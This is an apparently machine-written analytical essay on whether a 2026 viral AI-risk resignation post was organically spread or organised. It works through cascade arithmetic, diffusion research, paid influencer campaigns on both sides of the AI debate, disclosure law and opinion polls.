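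The new account is also weak evidence that the surge was organised. Investigators look at account age because a campaign that needs thousands of accounts has to create them, often all at once, but Coxon needed only one. Sacks added that any earlier posts must have been deleted, but an employee of a secretive company might have posted nothing, or might have deleted old posts before drawing public attention to the account.

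### Whether a campaign could buy such reach

Coxon's defenders reply that publicity doesn't make a belief false. They are clearly right, and Goertzel partly agrees, since he thinks Coxon is both sincere and well connected. Someone who believed that AI might kill everyone by 2030 would want as many people as possible to hear the warning. But as one of Althouse's commenters rightly pointed out, Coxon's sincerity doesn't show that nobody organised the launch, because people can coordinate in support of things they believe.

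So the planning matters mainly for two other questions: whether Coxon was honest about it and whether it explains the surge. Garrison Lovely addressed the second in Obsolete, writing that no astroturf campaign can get more than 100 million views on X in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. The industry has spent heavily on political influence, including payments to influencers, and the public still distrusts it.

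Lovely's argument refutes the idea that money can buy this kind of reach on demand, but it leaves open the more modest claim that publicists and friends first promoted a good story, which then spread through public interest and the feed. A frightened researcher leaving Anthropic is much easier to promote than an advertisement for data centres. Many industry messages may fail because people don't want to hear them, and a campaign can't do much about that.

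The movement's record is a stronger objection to the critics' view. The advocates who shared Coxon's post early had been sharing warnings about AI for years. Yudkowsky and Soares had a publisher, an alarming book title and, in Yudkowsky's case, the same communications firm. If this network could organise a surge like September's, it had good reason to do so sooner.

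## How far a few early sharers can carry a post

Even if Coxon's critics are right that somebody arranged the first shares, the ten or so people he asked for help could account for 169 million views only if strangers then passed the post along at a very high rate. A short formula shows how high that rate would have to be.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade is the chain of sharing in which each viewer may pass a post on to more viewers. Call the views that come directly from the first sharers S, and suppose that each view leads to R further views on average. The first S views lead to S × R more, those lead to S × R² more, and so on, so the total T is

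T = S + SR + SR² + SR³ + …

Multiplying both sides by R gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting this from the original series leaves T − TR = S, so T = S ÷ (1 − R). This works only if R is below 1, so that each round of sharing is smaller than the one before. If R is above 1, sharing keeps growing until the post runs out of new people to reach.

Duncan Watts, Jonah Peretti and Michael Frumin used this formula in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, and Harvard Business Review published a short version in 2007. Watts is a sociologist, and Peretti helped found the Huffington Post and BuzzFeed. The three advised big companies to buy a large first audience rather than hope that a message would take off from a handful of people, because a large audience brings in some more people even when few of its members share the message.

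Nobody has published S for Coxon's post. One million is a generous guess, since each of ten friends would have to bring in 100,000 views. The table applies the formula to one million and to 500,000. Watts and colleagues reported the values of R for real campaigns, except for 0.9 and 0.994.

| R | Where it comes from | Total if S is 1 million | Total if S is 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.041 | Campaign for a laundry detergent | 1.04 million | 0.52 million |
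| 0.583 | Petition for gun control | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| 0.769 | Appeal after Hurricane Katrina | 4.3 million | 2.2 million |
| 0.9 | Illustration | 10 million | 5 million |
| 0.972 | Best of seven advertisements on the Huffington Post | 35 million | 18 million |
| 0.994 | What Coxon's post would have needed | 170 million | 85 million |

Halving S always halves the total. When R is close to 1, a tiny drop in R can do the same. At an R of 0.99, a million first views become 100 million. At 0.98, where every hundred views lead to 98 more instead of 99, they become 50 million. An organiser can increase S by recruiting more friends, but R depends mostly on what everybody else does.

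### Whether sharing alone could have done it

The best advertisement in the table went from 4,073 paid views to 144,161, a 35-fold gain. Coxon's post would have needed a 170-fold gain. Some of the advertisement's extra views came from free publicity, so its R overstates the effect of sharing alone.

Like the 0.994, these values of R come from the final totals, so they describe how each campaign turned out but don't explain it. Anyone who guesses S can convert any total into an R, so the 0.994 needs checking against evidence other than the total.

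The post had only about one repost for every 1,030 views, so if it had spread through reposts alone, each would have had to bring in about 1,020 new views to keep R at 0.994. Most people don't have enough followers for that. A repost from a very large account could make up for hundreds from small ones, and links and quote-posts would have helped too, but ordinary users passing the post to their own followers can't explain the total number of views.

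Speed is another problem. The post had about half of its views by Wednesday morning. At an R of 0.994, a cascade needs about 117 rounds of sharing to reach half of its final total. If the post had 15 hours, each round had to take about eight minutes, including overnight in the US.

R was more likely well above 1 for some hours and then fell as fewer people were left who hadn't seen the post. At an R of 2, 1 million views grow to a total of 127 million in six rounds. Halving S would then delay the growth by one round and might barely change the final total.

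Early sharers can still matter, because a small cascade may die out by chance even when R is above 1. Suppose that each sharer recruits an average of 1.2 new sharers, and that the number varies randomly according to a Poisson distribution, a simple choice. A cascade that starts with one person will die out about 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for one that starts with ten. Ten friends could therefore have determined whether a post spread widely or few people noticed it, even if they added very little to its final size.

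### Views that no sharer supplied

The formula assumes that every view after the first S comes from an earlier view. This is clearly false for Coxon's post, which also drew views from press coverage and X's ranked feed. The survey *Online Social Network Analysis* (2015) cites a study by Myers and colleagues that found almost a third of the information travelling on Twitter came directly from outside the platform.

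With views from the press and other outside sources, the post could reach 170 million views without a nearly impossible R. If those sources add E views, the total becomes (S + E) ÷ (1 − R). With an R of 0.9, reaching 170 million takes a combined S and E of 17 million. The friends' 1 million would be about 6 per cent of that starting audience.

Views that come from ranking are harder to place in the formula. If X shows the post to a stranger because similar users liked it, earlier views helped cause the new one, so the new view counts towards R even though nobody chose to send that stranger the post. A high R may therefore reflect X's ranking as much as how keen people were to share.

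R also changes from round to round. In the detergent campaign, the 960,954 people in the first audience each brought in about 0.04 others on average, while the people they recruited each brought in about 0.14, possibly because people pay more attention to a friend than to a company's email. R could also fall between rounds, for example if a post that excites AI researchers means little to their relatives.

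### Broadcasts and chains of friends

A post can become popular by passing from friend to friend like flu, which is what people usually imagine when they say it went viral. It can also become popular by broadcast, where a huge number of people get it directly from one source, such as a celebrity's account. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) devised a way to tell the two apart in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*.

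The researchers drew each cascade as a tree, linking everyone who posted an item to the person they had probably got it from. They usually chose the account the user followed that had posted the item most recently, and estimated that they identified the right person about 95 per cent of the time. They called the average number of steps between all pairs of people in the tree its structural virality. If 99 people repost one celebrity, the average is just under 2, because nearly every pair connects through the celebrity. If 100 people pass an item along a single chain, the average is about 34.

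Goel and colleagues applied the measure to about 1.2 billion Twitter posts from July 2011 to June 2012 that linked to popular news, video, picture and petition sites. Most did not spread. For every ten people who introduced an item, only three more reposted it. About one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, an earlier study by the same group (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012), found much the same pattern on other platforms. *This Post Won't Go Viral*, a summary of that study on Messy Matters by one of the group, reports that only 1 to 4 per cent of cascades went further than one step.

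Some of the rare large cascades were almost pure broadcasts, a few branched through many generations, and others mixed the two. Typical ones were closer to broadcasts than the word "viral" suggests. Even among pictures and videos with at least 10,000 posts, the median structural virality was below 3. The median for petitions, which have fewer celebrities to promote them, was 7 or 8. The correlation between a cascade's size and its structural virality was only 0.2 for news and close to zero for everything else. Goel and colleagues concluded that popularity depends mainly on the size of the largest single broadcast.

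If that holds for Coxon's post, the critics have focused too much on the first fifteen minutes. Evan Hubinger's reply seems to have had more than 10 million views, ten times the assumed S, and X often shows a reply together with the post it answers. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026), the billionaire Bill Ackman quoted the post and called it worrying, and the political commentator Krystal Ball also took it up. Elon Musk, whose account has more followers than any other on X, probably sent people to the post by calling it a set-up, although most of its views came before that. All of them could have drawn attention to the post without being recruited.

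The view counts that journalists collected can't show how much of the post's spread was broadcast. *This is Viral* (Goel, 2013) points out that popularity rose rapidly in both broadcasts and long branching cascades, so the shape of the growth reveals little about how a post spread.

There are also reasons to doubt that these findings still apply. The data come from before Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and the feed can now show a post to a large audience without any famous account sharing it. The study also covered links, whereas Coxon posted text. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) notes that Juul and Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021, taking cascade size into account, and reached mixed conclusions. But there is little doubt that large cascades are rare, and that finding is the stronger evidence against the idea that a few friends can produce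 one on request.

### Why success is hard to predict

Even for professionals, predicting which post will spread is much harder than listing reasons for its success afterwards. Watts and colleagues describe a contest among 60 websites, all entered in the hope that they would spread, in which a roomful of experts failed to predict which site would get the most page views. They also say that people who create one hit can rarely repeat it.

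The Music Lab experiment, in which the same songs became much more popular in some separate groups of visitors than in others, suggests that this is more than a lack of skill. Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran two versions. In one, visitors saw how often others had downloaded each song, but the songs were in random order. In the other, the most downloaded songs came first. The hits in the second version were bigger and harder to predict. X's feed is more like that version, since it promotes what people have already reacted to.

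In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts showed new visitors false download counts that made the least popular songs look the most popular. Many of those songs kept their false lead, but the very best songs gradually recovered. Seeding a post also makes it look popular early, so the result suggests that an organiser can help a middling post a lot this way, and that a really appealing one may not need the help.

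In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict, before anyone had seen a tweet, how many retweets it would get. They used 852 million tweets with links, posted by 51 million users in February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

Information about what a tweet linked to explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in retweets, even when the models included how the same link had done before. Adding information about the sender raised this to at most 48 per cent, and almost all of that came from how many retweets the sender's earlier tweets had received. A forecaster using this model would have expected a post from Coxon's nearly empty account to spread very little.

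More data might not improve forecasts much. Martin and colleagues also simulated cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users, where they knew exactly who started each one and how infectious it was. When every item was equally infectious, this knowledge explained about 93 per cent of the variation in size. When infectiousness varied by just 15 per cent between items, it explained only about 60 per cent, and the rest was luck. The model is simplified and lacks the friendships and habits of real networks, but those probably wouldn't make forecasting easy.

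So whoever helped Coxon can't have known that the post would reach even a tenth of its eventual audience. This counts against the idea that its spread was planned and went exactly as intended. It also weakens one argument on Coxon's side, that the AI safety movement would have produced such a surge years earlier if it could. A network that promotes dozens of warnings may fail with nearly all of them and then succeed on a large scale with one, so its earlier failures wouldn't show that its help made no difference this time.

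### Passing on a link and changing one's mind

All the models so far treat an idea like flu, which a person can catch from a single contact. In 2007 the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued that people take up some things only after several others have done so. They called this complex contagion, and the flu-like kind simple contagion. One enthusiastic acquaintance is rarely enough to spread a belief that is risky or that other people might mock. A claim becomes more credible when several people vouch for it, and an odd practice becomes more respectable when several friends adopt it.

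A link spreads fastest through distant acquaintances, because they know people the sender doesn't. Demanding commitments spread better in a group of friends who all know one another, since each member hears about them from several others. Centola tested this in 2010 by assigning 1,528 people anonymous "health buddies" and inviting them to join an online health forum. When people's buddies were also connected to one another, 54 per cent joined, compared with 38 per cent when the connections were random.

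Daniel Romero, Brendan Meeder and Jon Kleinberg found a similar pattern on Twitter in 2011. Repeated exposure had a larger effect on whether people used politically controversial hashtags than on whether they used other hashtags. Petitions may be another example, because a signature is a small public commitment. In *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017), Chan, Lai and colleagues inferred from the timing of signatures on the Obama White House's petition site that successful petitions probably spread more from person to person than unsuccessful ones, though they couldn't observe the sharing directly.

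Reposting Coxon's warning takes a second and commits the user to nothing, and many who shared it may have thought it was nonsense. Telling colleagues that AI may kill them all by 2030 is much riskier. Most people would first want to hear it from more than one person, preferably people who hadn't all read the same thread. The view count therefore mostly measures simple contagion, in which a single exposure is enough for someone to pass a message on.

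For the same reason, the early sharers were better placed to reinforce the warning than to spread it widely. People who work on AI safety follow each other, so if ten of them share a post, many of the same followers will see it several times. That might help to convince those followers, but it doesn't help the post reach strangers. *Online Social Network Analysis* notes that larger cascades tend to come from topics that reach more than one community at the start. A campaign that only wanted views would have done better to recruit early sharers with large audiences outside AI safety.

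### An experiment on news coverage

Press coverage is the most obvious source of outside views, and unusually good evidence shows that it makes people talk. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets for their 2017 study, *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*.

The researchers began each trial by picking a broad subject, such as immigration or climate, and a group of two to five outlets willing to cover it. The outlets agreed on a narrower story and prepared their articles. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly picked one for publication. The other week showed how much people would have discussed the subject anyway. Editors normally publish stories when they think people are already interested, so without random timing it would be hard to tell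 whether the coverage caused the conversation.

Over the week of publication, the articles led to 13,166 additional social media posts about the broad subject, about 62.7 per cent of a normal day's volume. Spread over seven days, that is roughly 9 per cent more discussion than usual. The effect was similar for men and women, for supporters of both parties, and for users with more and less influence on Twitter.

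An average of about three small outlets did this. The Wall Street Journal covered Coxon on the first evening, and CNN did the next day. Scaling the result up would be rash, though, because the experiment excluded breaking news and measured posts on a broad subject rather than views of one post. Reporters also wrote about Coxon partly because his view count was so high. Their articles then sent more people to the post, and the cascade formula can't separate the two effects.

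Getting people to talk more about a subject doesn't necessarily change their minds. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four later experiments with a major outlet on what readers know and think about subjects such as crime and the economy. It describes the outlet's influence as limited.

### The repost data that could settle it

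Seeding could plausibly have kept Coxon's post spreading through its first hour. It could have kept the post from being missed by chance, given X's software some early reactions to learn from, and put the post in front of people such as Hubinger, whose own audiences were larger. But it couldn't have made millions of strangers react, and without their reactions, even a post seeded with a million views would have stopped spreading at a few million.

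X could show how much the early sharers mattered by releasing data on every repost and quote-post. The data would include the time of each share, the account behind it, which of the accounts that account followed had already shared the post, and how many views the share brought in. Account names could be replaced with codes. Researchers could then build the tree as Goel and colleagues did and add up the views that trace back to the people in Coxon's group chat.

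A large share of the views might trace back to the ten early sharers even if they were unnecessary, because the people who saw the post through them might have found it through the Journal ten minutes later. A better test is how many people shared the post in the first hour or two before anyone they followed had. If there were hundreds of these independent starters, the post would very probably have spread without the group chat. If almost every early chain of shares led back to the ten, and independent starters appeared only after the feed and the newspapers had picked the post up, the critics would have good evidence that the surge needed its organisers.

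The tree could also be small. If most views came from the For You feed, with no repost between Coxon and the viewer, it would matter much less who shared the post first.

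## Paid promotion on both sides of the AI debate

Groups on both sides of the AI debate pay for posts, videos and advertisements, and viewers often can't tell that someone paid for them. Nobody has shown that anyone paid for the first shares of Coxon's post, or who, if anyone, paid the publicity firm DEY. to book his interviews.

The money may pass through several organisations before it reaches the person who posts. In the best-documented American case, investors and executives gave to a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The super PAC gave to a non-profit, which hired a marketing agency, and the agency approached people with large followings. Critics call non-profits set up under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code "dark money" groups because, unlike super PACs, they don't have to name their donors.

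### Build American AI and Leading the Future

The super PAC is Leading the Future and the non-profit is Build American AI. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, Leading the Future has raised at least $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the AI company Perplexity. It had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025.

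In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's messages. According to Obsolete, the campaign had also tried to recruit Lorenz.

The campaign had two stages. In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, labelled her post of 1 April as an advertisement but didn't name the advertiser. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* found that the post had since gained a line about partnering with Build American AI. In the second stage, the agencies wanted videos about China. In a suggested script, the speaker said that China might get their children's personal data and take American jobs if it won the AI race. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid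 to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the agencies encouraged influencers to make such points while cooking or looking after children, and some refused because they didn't want to make their videos political.

OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had given them no funding or other support. Leading the Future had also claimed Palantir executives as supporters, but Palantir denied funding either group. In June OpenAI added that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and that the company does not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. That month Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, and OpenAI again denied it.

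OpenAI's denials may be accurate, because its president's money is separate from the company's. But people in Washington don't always make the distinction. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist there, says congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. According to WIRED, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the super PAC, though he says he has no part in running it.

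Lorenz and Johnston allege in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* that two seemingly opposed accounts on X were both linked to Build American AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI. "Jonathan Doomer", whom Obsolete calls John Doomer, said he had quit his job to warn the world about AI. He also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their cooling systems, and he answered one warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle.

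"Doomers are dumb" appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers, and posted ordinary jokes until October. Then, around the time the non-profit began campaigning in public, it and its opponent started posting about AI on the same day. The subject's popularity wouldn't explain why both started that day, though it might explain why a joke account took up AI. If the link is right, somebody on the industry's side invented an unhinged critic to argue with. Nobody has shown that kind of fakery in Coxon's case.

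In a separate case, Tyler Johnston, Lorenz's co-author, reported that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. The super PAC Leading the Future publicly replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor. Johnston also documented pornographic bot accounts boosting posts by groups that Leading the Future backs, though the accounts' activity doesn't show who hired them.

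### Urban Legend's tracked links

Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for more openness from AI companies. Its publication, Model Republic, released the largest investigation of paid posts about AI so far on 16 November. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Model Republic concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" taken money, over more than a year, to link to articles that mostly suited the AI industry.

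The evidence of paid promotion comes from the links influencers post. A reader who clicks on an influencer's shortened address passes through a site called mycreator.studio before reaching the article. The address carries a code for the influencer and the campaign, so someone can count the clicks each influencer brought in. Many of the final addresses also include "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. In 2022, WIRED found that Urban Legend, a marketing firm, was paying influencers per click or action. The firm's terms, preserved in a 2023 copy of its software, promise creators fees for "conversions", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation.

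Model Republic's judgement that the posts were "likely" paid for is fair. The links show that somebody tracked the posts through a system built for paying people, and one frequent poster publicly invited others to become paid influencers through Urban Legend. But no bank record or contract for these posts has been made public. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* presented the payments as fact, although it also noted that nothing conclusively connects the chipmaker Nvidia with the campaigns. Urban Legend declined to comment to Model Republic. Cybernews reported that influencers' new links began going through a different address the day after the firm received the findings.

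Most of the roughly 8,000 tracked posts were not about AI, but Model Republic found at least two dozen campaigns that were, each promoting one web address. The most common messages were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the Trump administration was right to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by a senior adviser to Innovation Council Action, another 501(c)(4).

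Some of the articles also appear to have been paid for. The site Trending Politics labelled four of its five articles in these campaigns as sponsored. Upward News, which sells "native editorial advertisements", ran an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours. A reader could therefore follow a paid post to a paid article and think that two people had independently reached the same view.

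These campaigns don't seem to share a single industry message. Build American AI's influencers warned Americans about Chinese AI, while Urban Legend's defended selling China the chips to build it. Brockman is unlikely to have welcomed the attacks on OpenAI as woke. Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI, so somebody probably paid the firm promoting them to spread worry.

Similar posts about chips had appeared earlier. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, reported in January that more than a dozen conservative influencers had posted suspiciously alike attacks on a bill to keep advanced chips from China. He suspected they had been paid but didn't establish it.

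### Innovation Council Action's $100 million

Innovation Council Action launched in March 2026 with a reported plan to spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda, though an announced budget can be a poor guide to what a group does. Its donors are unknown. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs the group, and David Sacks endorsed it. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found pages the group had taken offline that described worries about AI safety, jobs and energy as "hoaxes".

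Nearly three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* searched federal and state records and the advertising archives of Google and Meta and found no spending. The group's YouTube video about American AI companies had 15 views. A spokesperson said the reporting on its spending "remains accurate". That could be true, since a 501(c)(4) that doesn't spend directly on elections needn't disclose what it has raised or spent until it files an annual tax return. Model Republic's findings in November suggest that some of the group's activity may have been of a kind those archives don't record.

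### What the safety side pays for

People who want more regulation of AI also pay for promotion. Their closest equivalent to Leading the Future is Public First Action, whose only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which announced a $20 million gift in February 2026. By June the Public First network had spent more than $13 million on that year's primary elections, compared with more than $22 million by Leading the Future, according to Transformer. Public First Action describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", though Anthropic was worth $380 billion when it announced the gift.

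Much of the other money goes to people who already make videos about AI risk or want to. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) has funded the animation channel Rational Animations and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which makes films about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, offers creators money through its Digital Media Accelerator. It can afford to because Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021.

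ControlAI, a London group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, sponsors videos on established channels. In 2025 it sponsored a video about losing control of AI by the science channel SciShow, which disclosed the sponsorship to viewers. 80,000 Hours has bought sponsorships on YouTube for years, and presenters usually name it in the video, which helps a sponsor that wants viewers to visit its website.

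Unlike a $5,000 fee for reading out a script, a grant usually goes to someone who already holds the view, and it doesn't depend on how many people click. But it may pay their salary for years, which gives them a strong financial reason not to change their mind. They also post every day without a paid-promotion label. Nathan Calvin and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the first people to share Coxon's post, work for groups that take grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Very few of their followers would look up this funding, although they could.

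Disclosure by the funders is better. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish lists of their grants, so critics could add up the amounts. Nobody can do this for Urban Legend's clients. The published record is also lopsided because each side's opponents did most of the investigating. Johnston's watchdog investigated the industry's influencers, while the Capital Research Center and Amuse on X investigated the safety movement's donors. The safety side may have paid for posts that nobody has looked for as carefully.

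### The backlash against Coxon

On 25 September, seventeen days after Coxon posted, Johnston (2026) asked in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* whether the attacks on him and his allies were honest scepticism or an organised campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and picked out dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", or criticising METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

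All nine had been around for a long time and jumped straight after the resignation. Johnston thinks the interest in METR is probably explained by a 12 September essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies. Johnston found that a large part of the traffic came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, a16z, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the All-In podcast and the anti-regulation group Alliance for the Future.

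Johnston accepted that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and that they deserve scepticism too. He also acknowledged that some commentators in his sample had only uncertain links to the industry. Others posted heavily with no known links, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, and Jim Stewartson, a critic on the left who thinks the fear is industry hype.

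His method can show who was vocal, but it is much weaker evidence of a campaign. He chose the accounts because they were making these attacks, so we can't use the sample to estimate what share of all Coxon's critics had industry ties. The jump after 8 September would also be expected without any organisation, since people who dislike AI regulation had just seen a call for it reach more than 100 million views. Nor do industry ties show that critics were paid, because a venture capitalist with money in AI companies already has a financial reason to attack a proposed ban on improving models.

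The same weaknesses undermine the case against Coxon's early sharers. Johnston isn't neutral either, because he campaigns against the companies' conduct. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project in 2025 during its court fight with Elon Musk. His main conclusion, that the safety movement's accusers are open to their own accusation, still holds because it depends only on judging both sides by the same standard.

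### What American law makes people disclose

If a cosmetics company pays an influencer $5,000 to praise a lipstick, the influencer has to say so. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive advertising, and its guides require an endorser to disclose any "material connection" with the seller. A material connection is a payment, free product, job or family tie that people wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. The disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand. The influencer, the company and its agency can all be liable.

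The commission's power covers only commerce, however, and a video saying that America must beat China at AI doesn't advertise a product. Courts also protect political speech much more strongly than advertising. An influencer who must disclose being paid to promote lipstick can therefore generally take the same sum from Build American AI without disclosing it.

Election law fills little of this gap. When a political committee pays to place an advertisement on someone else's website or app, the Federal Election Commission requires the ad to carry a notice of who paid for it. It doesn't require influencers to disclose that a committee paid for a post on their own accounts. The committee must report the expense, but the report may name only an agency, not the influencer. If a 501(c)(4) pays for a message about chips or China that mentions no candidate, federal election law usually doesn't apply.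 A few states, including California and Texas, require labels on some paid political posts.

TikTok's own rules ban paid political content, including payments to creators for making it, but a moderator may not recognise a video of a mother praising American innovation in her kitchen as political. Strahle's "advertisement" label probably went beyond what the law required, but it told viewers little because it didn't name the advertiser, which is what they would want to know.

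Labels don't always help people recognise paid promotion either. In a 2016 experiment, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed people online articles that advertisers had paid for, with the usual labels, and fewer than one in ten recognised them as advertising.

### What the money buys

Good figures on cost and reach together exist for only one of these campaigns, Build American AI's advertisements to recruit supporters.

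| Campaign | Known cost | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI's recruitment advertisements, to early March 2026 | $500,000 to $600,000 | 10 to 12 million views; at least 500,000 claimed sign-ups |
| Build American AI's influencer videos | Offers of $5,000 per TikTok video; total unknown | Unknown |
| Urban Legend's AI campaigns | Unknown | About 14 million followers; clicks unpublished |
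| Innovation Council Action's YouTube video | Unknown | 15 views by June 2026 |
| Public First's spending on primaries | More than $13 million | Unknown |

Reports differ on whose followers make up the 14 million. TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* counts the followers of all the participating influencers, but Cybernews counts only those of the influencers who backed Nvidia's exports. Either way, the figure includes some people several times, and most followers never see a given post. Urban Legend needs click counts to pay its influencers, but it hasn't published them.

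Build American AI paid about 5 cents per view and a little over a dollar per supporter. At that price, the 169 million views of Coxon's first post would have cost about $8.5 million, which Leading the Future could easily afford. The comparison is rough because advertising platforms and X count views differently. A rich group could buy as many views over a few months, but would find it much harder to buy 164,000 reposts. Garrison Lovely's argument that money can't buy such reach does hold for a single day on X.

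None of these figures shows that anyone changed their mind, and the safety movement has the same problem. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared the cost-effectiveness of AI safety channels on YouTube by estimating how many minutes of viewing each dollar bought, adjusted for their own ratings of the audience and the message. That is a sensible way to compare channels, but it doesn't measure whether viewers were persuaded.

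Research suggests that political advertisements have small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements, mostly from the 2016 presidential race, in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Paid messages about AI might have larger effects, because people know far less about AI policy than they knew about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. But the experiments made sure that participants saw the advertisements, and someone scrolling through TikTok may not.

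The buyers may be able to influence Congress without persuading the public. Transformer compares Build American AI's list of supporters with Stand With Crypto, a non-profit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Few of Stand With Crypto's members became effective organisers, but they occasionally wrote to Congress and visited the Capitol, and politicians found them harder to dismiss than a handful of executives. Build American AI's supporters may not agree with it. One of its advertisements told people that "Congress must act now", while its template letter asks legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival Public First Action, calls the list "vaporware". But a member of Congress who hears that half a million people have signed up can't easily tell how many of them support the group's aims.

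## Whether attention became concern: the opinion polls

By the end of September 2026, pollsters were reporting that most Americans saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity, but they had been getting similar answers since 2023. Few of the questions they asked that September had also been asked earlier in the year, so it is hard to tell whether concern had recently risen.

### The September polls

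The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting five days after Coxon posted. It asked how great they thought the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called this almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, together the 63 per cent that most coverage quoted. Another 15 per cent saw a very small risk and 7 per cent none, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. The remaining 15 per cent or so presumably didn't know.

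In the same poll, 48 per cent of Americans agreed that AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue because of the benefits. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that the other 22 per cent didn't know. Public First polled 12,407 people across six countries. 72news.ru presents the national figures as levels of worry, but its American figure of 47.7 per cent matches the share who wanted a pause, so the others are probably shares for a pause too. In five of the six countries, they range from 45.1 per cent in Germany to 50.8 per cent in Britain, so the American result wasn't unusual. Spain was the least worried of the six, and its only reported figure is the 39.8 per cent who wanted development to continue.

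Public First also asked whether AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings. About half of Americans thought they do, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were meant to make the products look powerful. The question was about company leaders, so it doesn't show how many people believed Coxon.

Reuters and Ipsos finished a four-day online poll of 1,277 adults on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 per cent said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August, and 11 per cent said its impact was positive. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13 per cent thought it would be bad.

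On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing so by themselves. Coxon's warning was mostly about the second danger. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried about people using the models to harm others.

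### What people thought before the post

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions of AI is rare, because most surveys are run only once. One of the best exceptions is Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

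Nearly all of that rise had happened by 2023, when the figure was also 52 per cent. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a product that anyone could try probably did more to worry Americans than any warning since. Among adults under 30, though, concern has kept rising, and in June it reached 55 per cent, a majority for the first time.

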